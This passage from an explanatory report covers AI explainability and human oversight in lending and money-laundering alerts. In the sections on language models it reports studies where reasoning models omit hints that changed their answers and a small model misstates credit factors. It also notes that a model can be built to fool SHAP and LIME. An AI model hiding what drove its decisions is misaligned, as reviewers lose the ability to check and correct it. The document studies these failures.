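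Factors that matter only in combination cause a different problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of an applicant with four weaknesses. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the combined factors, so a notice that lists only the two largest reasons names the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons named.

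Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would change the outcome does not solve this. If either of two faults is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that three standard tests of faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model) can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. A lender could therefore pick the test that its explanations pass. The researchers argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide the choice. For US refusal notices, they favour comparing the applicant with someone near the approval line, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short.

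A lender could also design a model that makes SHAP and LIME give misleading explanations. Both tools run the model on artificial applicants, and Pratama and Tseng cite research showing that a model's designer can exploit this. A regulator who suspects discrimination therefore needs to test the model directly.

An explanation is easy to check if it names a change that would have led to a different decision. The EU's Court of Justice suggested that an agency might give this kind of explanation. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have lent without the missed payment in March, a reviewer can delete the payment and run the model again. But many different changes may lead to approval, and the bank chooses which one to mention.

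### Models that people can read

A lender can avoid these problems by using a model that people can read, so that a reviewer can check the calculation that produced the refusal. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) lists kinds such as additive models, which sum a separate effect for each factor, lists of if-then rules, and scorecards with small whole-number points chosen by an algorithm. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use only models of this sort, because an explanation added afterwards may misrepresent how the model works.

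Readable models can be less accurate. Pratama and Tseng compared logistic regression, a simple formula close to a scorecard, with more complex models on 6,517 applications not used to train any of the models.

| Model | Defaults missed, out of 1,422 | Good borrowers refused, out of 5,095 | Decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 473 | 570 | 16.0% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 370 | 44 | 6.4% |
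| Combination of five complex models | 364 | 40 | 6.2% |

A person reviewing the logistic regression would have to correct about 60% of its mistakes, without making any new ones, to match the random forest. Few reviewers are likely to manage that, so the case for using the more complex model is strong here. The case for combining five models is much weaker, because the combination avoids only ten more mistakes than the random forest.

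However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to readable models. Pratama and Tseng tested logistic regression, one of the simplest, but not additive models or rule lists, which might have closed much of the gap. They also set each model's cut-off by a statistical rule that does not account for what a bad loan costs a bank.

Even a simple type of model can become hard to follow when it is fitted to real data. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once. An underwriter could read all 200 rules in a list and still not know how the list treats seasonal businesses.

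### A language model's account of its reasons

Because loan officers do not find tables of SHAP values easy to read, some developers have a language model turn them into prose. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the figures for an applicant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model put the risk of default at 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan. The language model omitted the loan's size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plans, though the figures showed that all three had lowered the predicted risk. Pratama and Tseng suspect that it relied on general ideas about credit, such as that ventures are risky.

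This was one case with an old model of 2.7 billion parameters, and newer models can do better. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanation of a refused German loan, which gave every value, direction and rank correctly. A bank need not trust either model, because a simple program can check whether the text names the main factor and gets each direction right. If the text fails the check, the bank can send a standard letter instead.

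Checking is harder when the language model makes the decision itself, because there are no separate figures to compare its reasons with. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) describes a test in which language models acted as mortgage underwriters and judged matched versions of real applications, one set in a mainly White area and the other in a minority area. One model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, so an auditor who compared only refusal rates would have missed a difference in its reasons. When it refused both versions, it gave more reasons for the minority one. In New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the version set in a Hispanic area and 2.56 for the version set in a White area.

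Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which looks like a record of how they decided. To test whether it is, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its working mentions the hint. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

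In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. These figures are approximate because different ways of judging what counts as a mention changed the overall rate by up to 13 percentage points.

A bank's reviewer may see only a model's final answer, which is less informative than its written reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword count and found that models acknowledged a hint they had been given in 87.5% of their reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of their answers. A bank that uses such a model should therefore let reviewers read the reasoning too.

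*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's working can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The model might leave out one influence and still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately. But the omission can matter a great deal to a reviewer. If a branch manager's note that the baker "seems unreliable" changed the decision, and the model's reasons mention only cash flow, the reviewer will not know to discount the note. The bank could check the note's influence by removing it and running the case again several times, but it can only do this for facts it already suspects.

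### What a decision record needs

Suppose the baker complains a year later about the refused kitchen loan. To defend the refusal, the bank needs to know what happened at the time.

| The record should hold | So that someone can check |
|---|---|
| The inputs | Whether the data about the baker were correct |
| The model version | Whether the bank has changed the model since |
| The output | What the model recommended |
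| What the reviewer saw | Whether the clerk had the full file or only a score |
| The decision and its reason | Whether the clerk followed the model, and why |

The bank should save the model's answer and the explanation exactly as the clerk saw them, because it cannot rely on recreating them from the inputs later. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a language model may give different answers to the same input, and a second run of SHAP may produce different reasons. If a supplier runs the model, the bank also needs to be told of each update, or the recorded model version may be wrong.

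US lenders have another reason to record each stage separately. According to the CFPB, the reasons in a refusal notice must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors in the score. If the applicant passed on the score but an underwriter then refused the loan, the reasons must be factors the underwriter reviewed. If the score was borderline and an underwriter then refused the loan, the notice must include reasons from both stages.

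The clerk's reason is the easiest part of the record to fake, even by accident. If the software fills in the reason box with the AI's explanation and the clerk presses "confirm", the bank has recorded the AI's reason under the clerk's name. Having the clerk fill in a blank box takes longer, but it gives an examiner some evidence of what the clerk thought.

### The BIS paper on limited explainability

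*Managing explanations* is an occasional paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, and does not set BIS policy. In it, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues examine what regulators should do about models that nobody can fully explain. They note the irony that, under existing guidance on model risk, a model that is hard to explain gets a higher risk rating, which brings stricter demands for explanation.

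They suggest that regulators demand more explanation where a decision affects customers or could cause large losses, and less elsewhere. For critical decisions, banks would use readable models or apply several explanation methods to a complex one. Developers would have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one. On Pratama and Tseng's figures, a developer could justify choosing a random forest over logistic regression, but would have difficulty justifying the combination of five models over the random forest.

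Their boldest proposal is a waiver for models that fall slightly short of the standard for explanation but perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its output, and be ready to stop using it quickly. Where banks use such models to calculate how much capital they must hold, regulators could allow the models only for some types of loan, or set a minimum requirement that applies even if the model produces a lower figure.

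The proposed safeguards also include human oversight. But a reviewer who cannot tell why the model refused a loan can only assess the application from scratch, which loses much of the saving from automation. Stability tests and the power to stop the model do not require a reviewer to know the reasons for each decision, so a regulator granting a waiver could rely on them more.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that supervisors will need training to understand the explanations banks submit. Better tools may also help. In August 2025, the BIS began Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA to prototype such tools for supervisors, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025).

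### Tests without a reader

In these tests of SHAP, LIME and models' stated reasoning, researchers compared explanations with the model, with each other or with an earlier run. They involved no loan officers and never asked anyone to use an explanation to decide on a loan. Pratama and Tseng cite studies in which readers preferred explanations written by a language model to tables of figures, but people may prefer an explanation without catching more errors.

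## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Researchers test whether people improve on an AI's decisions by showing its advice to randomly chosen decision-makers and comparing them with others who work without it. Because the choice is random, a later difference between the groups probably comes from the advice. In lending, some lenders improved on the AI's recommendations, while others would have done better to accept them.

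### Choosing borrowers with a fair or a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Their earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the set-up.

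The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. To show how well they would do a job, the applicants added sets of four numbers for five minutes. To show how they would treat a lender, they chose how much to pay back after receiving 100 points, worth €4.30, which were then tripled to 300. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant had performed, including those the professionals would later turn down.

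The researchers trained two kinds of AI on these results. The discriminatory AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair AI did not use gender or nationality.

The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. Bankers decided who would get a loan and recruiters who would get a job, and their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed. About a third of the professionals worked alone, a third with the fair AI and a third with the discriminatory one. Those with an AI saw its grade for each applicant and for each characteristic it had considered. The researchers also told them which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

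The professionals largely ignored the advice. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, although the researchers had predicted that they would trust the fair one more. Afterwards, the professionals rated the two as equally fair.

| Average result of the chosen applicants | No AI | Discriminatory AI | Fair AI |
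|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers' choices: points repaid | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| If the bankers had followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Recruiters' choices: sums completed | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| If the recruiters had followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without an AI, the bankers did no better than picking applicants at random, and having one did not improve their choices. Ignoring gender and nationality made the fair AI less accurate, but its choices would still have earned the bankers more than their own did. The table may overstate how well both AIs did, because the researchers didn't test them on a separate group of applicants. The task also differed from a banker's work, because it involved guessing how much a stranger would repay in a game.

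### What happened to bias

Without an AI, the professionals on average favoured women and Germans. The preference for women seems to come mainly from the recruiters, since the bankers showed no clear bias by gender, nationality or age.

Both AIs reduced the bias against men. The fair AI gave no grade for gender, and the discriminatory AI graded men higher, which offset the professionals' own bias against them. In their executive summary, Gaudeul and colleagues also say that the discriminatory AI introduced a bias against women. Their breakdown by the professional's gender shows this most clearly among men, who favoured women when they worked alone and men when they used the discriminatory AI.

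The discriminatory AI also led professionals to choose fewer Italians. Its effect was larger among the Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians on their own. The fair AI did not change the German professionals' bias against Italians.

These professionals picked up the AI's bias although they rejected nearly half of even its strongest recommendations. A regulator who only counted overrides would have thought them independent. The clerks in the earlier example, who confirmed 98% of refusals, would pass on nearly all of a model's discrimination, but a much lower rate of agreement doesn't show that reviewers are removing it.

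The researchers had also recorded the professionals' own preferences beforehand. Those who said they preferred German applicants, for example, were more likely to choose them, and this link was about equally strong with the fair AI, the discriminatory AI and no AI. A bank could therefore buy a fair model, have it audited and still discriminate through its staff. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend testing the decisions made after human review as well as the AI's recommendations.

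### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, and seven of them also joined group workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and when its interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the employer first. They believed they were better than an AI at judging individual circumstances and soft qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

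A sample of thirteen volunteers can't establish how common these views are, but the complaint about feedback fits the results. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override them. These professionals could override the AI and often did, but they had no way to learn when overriding it was the right decision.

Professionals who said in the questionnaire that they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed its recommendations. A bank that surveys its underwriters about automation bias may therefore learn little about how they decide.

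### Risk scores and caution

In an earlier online experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) studied workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who made predictions with the help of a computer's risk assessment. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk on their experiments in lending and pretrial release, reports that people shown these assessments made more biased decisions and became more risk-averse.

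Greater caution can change whom a bank lends to even if the score is right. Suppose an underwriter normally accepts any borrower whose risk of default seems below 15%. The underwriter would have put the baker's risk at 12%, but refuses the loan after seeing "12% risk of default" at the top of the file. The bank has tightened its lending policy without anyone deciding to. The participants weren't loan officers, who see such figures every day and may be less alarmed by them.

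### Explanations that raise trust

Some explanations make people trust an AI more without helping them find its mistakes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a pilot experiment in which members of the public made peer-to-peer lending decisions with AI recommendations. The pilot tested explanations that gave the predicted outcome of each choice, such as the expected profit from a loan. Participants could tell right recommendations from wrong ones to some extent whatever explanation they saw, but those who saw predicted outcomes tended to be worse at it. Their final decisions were about as good as other participants'.

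A predicted profit is a poor check on a recommendation because both come from the same model. If the model underestimates a borrower's risk, it will probably overestimate the profit too, and the reviewer will see the same error in both.

Conversation with a language model can also make people rely too much on AI advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy from eleven facts, including income, credit history and the size of the loan. They decided first on their own, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. Some could question an assistant about the AI's reasons, while others had a dashboard of explanations. Those with the assistant understood the AI better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. People relied on it even more when language-model agents ran the conversation.

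The agents in this experiment explained another model's recommendation and did not choose the borrowers, but the result still matters to a bank that wants to replace tables of figures with a chat window. An underwriter who asks five questions and gets fluent answers may feel that they have checked the loan, even though every answer came from the system they were meant to check.

### Explanations that improved overrides

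Explanations worked better in a field experiment with people who evaluated real loan applications. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, gave evaluators either a little or a lot of information about each applicant, and either showed or hid the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone.

The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gain came from a small number of cases. Lu said in an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that showing the reasons had little effect on how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but made their disagreements more selective. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. They therefore corrected more of the algorithm's mistakes for each one they introduced, in terms of the error-rate model. Evaluators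 who disagreed too often made the results worse.

The most useful warning sign was an apparent contradiction in the algorithm's output. For instance, if it recommended refusing the baker but listed mostly strengths, such as steady income and no missed payments, an evaluator would have good reason to open the file. People also disagreed with the algorithm because they reached decisions differently, but this kind of disagreement did not improve the results.

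Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a related result from a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. An explanation is easier to challenge when the reviewer has other information to compare it with. A clerk who gets a score and four reasons without the customer file can notice an odd reason but cannot check whether it is true.

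Evaluators in these two field experiments could use the explanations to look for mistakes in a file. Predicted profits gave people in the pilot nothing new to check. The JRC's professionals also saw a grade for each characteristic and did not benefit. But every professional with an AI saw those grades, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanations.

### Credit committees that expected a score

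A score can also improve decisions by making people work harder. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomised trial at a bank that lends to small businesses and relies heavily on soft information, such as a loan officer's impression of the owner. A committee evaluates each application. The researchers gave some committees a credit score before they decided, told others that the score would arrive after their evaluation, and compared both with committees that had no score.

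Committees with scores got through more work, needed less involvement from managers and made more profitable loans. The improvement came from difficult applications, where committees put in more effort and reached more decisions. According to Innovation Growth Lab, output rose almost as much when committees expected to see the score only after they had finished. Those committees had learned nothing new about the borrower, so the score must have raised their output in some other way.

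Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score gave committee members a stronger incentive to use what they already knew. Without a score, a manager might find it hard to tell whether a committee had passed on an application because the case was difficult or because nobody wanted to spend an hour on it. When the manager can compare the committee's answer with a score, it is harder for members to blame the difficulty of the case.

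This is another reason to have reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer, as Berger and colleagues propose. But the bank has to reward good judgement when it compares the two answers. If managers treat every disagreement with the score as a mistake, committees will try to guess the score, and the bank will lose their independent opinion.

### Suppliers who could adjust the AI's limit

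Lenders who know their borrowers can improve on an AI's recommendation. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that sold to customers on credit. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, whose neural network scored nearly 500,000 of their customers and recommended how much credit to give each one.

In November 2018 the researchers randomly gave about half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. Credit2B told these suppliers to move it if they had private information about a customer. The others still saw a fixed recommendation, and neither group knew about the experiment. Many suppliers without the slider already departed from the recommendation, so the experiment compared more human discretion with less and had no group in which the AI decided alone.

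The suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than the others did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, which moved credit towards customers the AI had rated as riskier without raising total lending.

Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider. Costello and colleagues counted a payment as a default once it became overdue, so many of the customers who defaulted may have paid just a few weeks late. But these suppliers also sent fewer debts to collection agencies, and their customers' credit scores rose by two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

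The gains came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. Suppliers with the slider did no better than the others on listed companies or on private ones that were on social media. The researchers suggest that the AI's advice already reflected the public information about those companies. A mill owner, however, can know that a bakery has just won a contract to supply a hospital, and that information may not reach the AI for months.

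Discretion made payment performance worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. However, the suppliers with the slider saw a much larger increase in orders overall, so some may have knowingly accepted slower payment in return for sales. That choice would be a mistake by the standard of a model trained only to predict late payment.

The instructions may have mattered as much as the slider. Credit2B told the suppliers what kind of information justified a change, using an email, an online seminar and a reminder in the software. The JRC's professionals had asked for this kind of guidance. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare, although they used a machine-learning search for differences between groups as a check.

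### Car loans with and without underwriters

An experiment with car loans gives the strongest evidence against leaving lending decisions to people. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to the machine or to its human underwriters. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships resulted in 140,000 loans.

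Loans underwritten by people earned a profit of 26.4%, and those underwritten by the machine earned 2.7 percentage points more. Borrowers whose loans the machine underwrote were 1.6 points less likely to default. They also paid interest rates about 0.44 points higher, or roughly $66 more in the first year on a $15,000 loan. The lender's better performance therefore came partly from charging customers more.

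The underwriters had an incentive to make some bad loans. The lender bids against rivals for loans that dealers arrange, and it required special permission and a higher rate when a risky borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win the bid could keep the loan just below that threshold and offer a low rate. They approved riskier borrowers just below the threshold than the machine did. After three years, the default rate on loans in that range was 8 percentage points (38%) lower for the machine than for the underwriters.

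The later journal version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but that people's results got much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, meaning their outcomes were harder to predict. In this experiment, the machine had its biggest advantage on the hard cases, which is awkward for banks that plan to automate the easy ones and send the hard ones to staff.

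But the underwriters didn't see the machine's recommendations, so the experiment shows what happens when a lender replaces people with a machine and provides little evidence about people who review an AI's decisions. An underwriter who saw that the machine had rejected a loan just below the approval cutoff might have reconsidered, or might have approved it anyway to win the bid.

### A banker's final say over investment advice

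A human decision-maker can also affect whether customers accept good advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to give customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from a banker who had the final say over the AI's suggestions. The bankers' involvement did not lower the quality of the advice.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker had taken part, especially for riskier decisions, and they ended up better off as a result. This gives a bank a reason to keep a banker involved even when the banker doesn't improve the advice. But a banker who approves whatever the AI suggests would also make customers more likely to follow its mistakes, which could harm them.

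### Why the results differ

People helped most when they knew something the AI didn't. This could explain why the suppliers studied by Costello and colleagues did best with obscure customers, while the underwriters studied by Jansen and colleagues did worst with complex loans. A supplier may have dealt with an obscure customer for years, whereas a car underwriter sees a stranger's application from a dealer. A loan can be difficult because the file lacks important facts, which someone who knows the borrower can supply, or because the facts in the file are hard to weigh, which a computer usually does better. If this explanation is right, a bank should send the application from the bakery behind the roadworks to a branch manager who has walked down the street, and would gain little by sending it to an underwriter 200 miles away.

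Incentives also explain part of the difference. The car underwriters wanted to win bids, and the credit committees worked harder when someone could compare their decisions with a score. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found a similar pattern in one FinTech lender's records. Loan officers added more profit when they used more soft information, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. The study had no randomised comparison.

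Feedback may matter too. A supplier finds out within weeks whether a customer has paid, and can adjust the credit limit on the next order. The JRC's professionals made twelve choices without learning how any of them had turned out. Most bank lending is closer to the JRC experiment, because a borrower may take years to default and the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

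The suppliers could also use a slider to make small changes, such as lowering a limit by 5% because of a slight doubt, so a mistaken doubt would do little harm. The JRC's professionals, by contrast, had to choose one applicant and reject the other. A bank could adopt the slider approach by letting an underwriter offer the baker £30,000 instead of £40,000 and requiring a second opinion for any larger departure from the AI's recommendation. This would help less if the AI recommended refusing an applicant outright, because a small adjustment would not turn a refusal into a loan.

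These explanations fit the results, but the researchers did not test most of them separately. The suppliers had private information, quick feedback, a slider and clear instructions all at once. To find out which of these a bank needs, someone would have to vary them one at a time with the same lenders and the same AI.

### Years of routine review

Short experiments can't show how lenders' use of AI advice will change over the years. Costello and colleagues followed payments for two months, and the JRC's professionals made their choices in one sitting, but an underwriter may review an AI's recommendations for ten years. Lenders using a new tool may be unusually careful with it or unusually suspicious of it. Over time they might learn where the AI goes wrong, stop checking because it is nearly always right, or lose the skill of judging a file without it.

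Short experiments also can't easily reproduce how rarely a good AI is wrong. If an AI makes mistakes in 3% of files, about 69% of sessions with twelve files will contain no mistake. Researchers testing whether people catch errors therefore need a less accurate AI, planted errors or far more files. The first two make errors more common than they are at work, and so easier to catch.

The car-loan experiment followed loans for three years, but it can't show how reviewers change over time, because its underwriters weren't acting as reviewers. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to define and measure an algorithm's effects on people who use it repeatedly. A large bank could run such an experiment as part of its ordinary work by hiding the AI's recommendation on a random 2% of files each month and comparing its underwriters'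 decisions on those files with their decisions on the rest. If their unaided decisions got worse from year to year, the bank would know that they were losing the skill it relied on.

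## How firms and customers share decisions with AI in practice

In the German banks that researchers have studied most closely, software recommends whether to approve each loan application, and people decide the unclear and unusual ones. British firms say in surveys that they keep people involved in nearly everything their AI agents do. But these surveys record what firms have installed, and a firm's description of its oversight can differ a good deal from what its reviewers do.

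### Consumer loans in Germany

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) investigates who influences decisions on consumer loans in Germany. The researchers, most of whom work at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, first searched published research and used it to map the people and systems in the lending process. They corrected the map after a discussion among 13 experts from banks, credit agencies, universities and consumer groups, and again after interviewing 19 people. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The other nine included debt counsellors and staff of the credit agency SCHUFA and the financial regulator BaFin.

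In the lending process studied, which covers loans of up to about €1 million, the bank's software combines a customer's account history with an outside credit score and shows a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear answer, so the adviser passes the file to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system. The software follows fixed rules set by managers and does not use machine learning, so the study is better evidence about people working with automation in general than about people working with newer AI.

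The interviewees stressed that people make the decisions. One credit risk expert described analysts who approve some loans despite poor ratings and refuse others despite good ones. HIIG's own summary, *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), describes a smaller role for front-desk staff, who have no authority to decide when the data are clear. Both accounts can be right if the people who decide are mainly the analysts. How much the analysts decide would then depend on how many applications are rated yellow, and the researchers give no figure for this. If it were 15%, a manager who narrowed the yellow band to 5% of applications would take two-thirds of those decisions away from the analysts, even though their formal role would stay the same.

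People also make the decision when a case does not fit the software. One adviser recalled a couple on parental leave who got a mortgage because a colleague agreed to process the application manually. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would easily cover the gap, but the system classed him as having no income. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and consider it a human role missing from earlier lists.

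The same freedom can hurt customers. An adviser complained of colleagues who turn down a sound business because the bank once had a default in that sector. A financial researcher reported hearing a bank's representative say that an employee's bad gut feeling is enough to stop a consumer loan, even if everything else looks good.

Someone has to notice that a case is special, and online applications make that harder. A banking expert pointed out that the forms have no free-text field, so applicants whose circumstances don't match the boxes cannot explain them. The baker whose sales fell during roadworks, for example, would have nowhere to mention the roadworks. Züger and colleagues warn that customers who apply without help may become the only humans in the loop, because the outcome depends on how well they fill in the form.

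### What influences the people who decide

Züger and colleagues sorted the influences on advisers and analysts into three levels.

| Level | Influences |
|---|---|
| The bank and its surroundings | Staff shortages, pressure to automate, the law, the bank's business goals and structure |
| The people | Contact with the customer, freedom to decide, understanding of the system, incentives, the bank's attitude to errors, experience, view of their own profession |
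| The system | Data, transparency and screen design, supervision, type of software, handling of special cases, complexity of the decision, correction of faults |

Incentives and the bank's attitude to errors could discourage overrides even where the rules allow them. An analyst whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on the volume of lending. Staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. If an analyst approves a loan against a red light and the borrower defaults, the decision can be traced to the analyst, but nobody finds out when an analyst refuses a good borrower on the system's advice.

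Many employees also misunderstood the software. Advisers who used it every day called it AI, while managers explained that it ran on fixed rules, and even some experts overestimated what it could do. Someone who thinks a rule-based system learns from experience may assume that it already accounts for parental leave.

These findings come from interviews, and some interviewees had a stake in the value of human judgement. The researchers did not measure how often staff overrode the system or whether the overrides were right. They suggest that later studies compare human oversight with full automation.

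### Finding out from records whether overrides help

A lender can learn more from its own files. Credit departments call it a low-side override when an underwriter approves someone the model would refuse, and a high-side override when an underwriter refuses someone the model would approve.

Underwriters can appear to pick out the better risks when defaults are below predictions across all the bank's borrowers. Suppose underwriters approve 200 applicants with a predicted default rate of 20%, and only 24 (12%) default. If the economy did well and the bank's other borrowers also defaulted at 60% of the predicted rate, the bank should have expected 12% from any 200 applicants with those scores, and the underwriters would have added nothing. The lender cannot make this comparison for high-side overrides, because the refused applicants have no loans to repay.

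The link Chen and colleagues found between soft information and profit could also arise because officers who use a lot of soft information have customers who are easier to get to know.

### The Earnest settlement

A lender can study its overrides only if it records them, which Earnest Operations, an American student-loan company, allegedly did not do. In July 2025 the company agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation by the Massachusetts Attorney General, while denying the allegations and any breach of the law.

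Earnest's models scored applicants and recommended whether to lend and at what interest rate. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which sets out the allegations and the terms, company policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. But until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the models on both approval and price. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, even if the applicant's score meant a higher rate. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no policy on how to weigh them and no practice for recording exceptions. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments.

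The Attorney General alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier decisions on refinancing. If so, the model would still have reflected some of the underwriters' judgement even after they were removed.

The company's staff also struggled to give reasons for refusing applicants. When they refused someone manually, they chose a reason from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the real reasons, so staff picked a different one. When the software failed to produce a specific reason for a refusal, an employee had to work out why the model had declined the application, without any insight into the model.

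The Attorney General also criticised the automated decisions. One model marked applicants down for the average default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Another rule automatically refused anyone without at least a green card. The case therefore doesn't support assuming that either people or software are safer.

Under the settlement, Earnest must prevent overrides from breaking discrimination law, review its underwriters' decisions every year and keep records of them for four years. It must also store each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used that prediction, the outcome and any later repayment history. An auditor could use these records to calculate how low-side overrides turned out. The duties for human underwriters apply only as far as Earnest still uses underwriters, so the company could also comply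 by leaving every decision to its models, which have their own testing requirements.

### A money-laundering alert from detection to report

Banks process far more money-laundering alerts than disputed loans, and customers usually never learn about the alerts. Suppose the baker borrows £38,000 from a cousin's company after the bank refuses the loan for the oven. Two days later, the bakery sends £35,000 to an oven manufacturer in Italy. The bank's monitoring software detects a payment from an unfamiliar company to a small business that quickly sent most of the money abroad, a common pattern in money laundering.

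The table follows the alert through a typical British bank. Firms differ in how far they have automated the middle steps.

| Step | What happens to the bakery's alert | Who usually does it | What UK rules require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software flags the two payments | Software | The bank must monitor customers' transactions, by means it chooses |
| Scoring | A model rates the alert 62 out of 100 | Software | Controls suited to the bank's risks |
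| Triage | The alert goes to an analyst because it scored above 40 | Software, under limits set by people | No express duty to have a person read every alert |
| Investigation and drafting | A language model summarises the account and drafts a case note, and the analyst checks both | Software and a person | Staff who suspect money laundering must report it internally |
| Decision to report | The bank's nominated officer considers the case | A person | The officer must be an individual and must consider the internal report |
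| Closure or report | The bank closes the case or reports it to the National Crime Agency | A person decides and software may send the report | The bank must report suspicion promptly and must not tip off the customer |

If the analyst finds the oven manufacturer's invoice, the case ends at the fourth step. If not, the analyst may pass the case to the nominated officer, whom the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require most firms to appoint. The threshold for suspicion is low, since the English courts ask whether the person thinks there is a more than fanciful possibility of money laundering. Bank employees can go to prison for failing to report a suspicion, so they have a strong reason to report doubtful cases.

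These rules put a person in charge of the decision to report, but most alerts are closed without a report. If the bakery's alert had scored 35, the software could have closed it before anyone saw it. Suppose the bank has 2,000 alerts a day, as in the earlier example, and its software closes 1,400 of them. If 0.5% of those closures are wrong, the bank misses seven suspicious cases a day, and no customer will complain about them. The duty to report depends on what a person knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect, and an employee who never sees an alert has less chance to suspect anything. The bank could still be breaking its duty to run an effective monitoring system.

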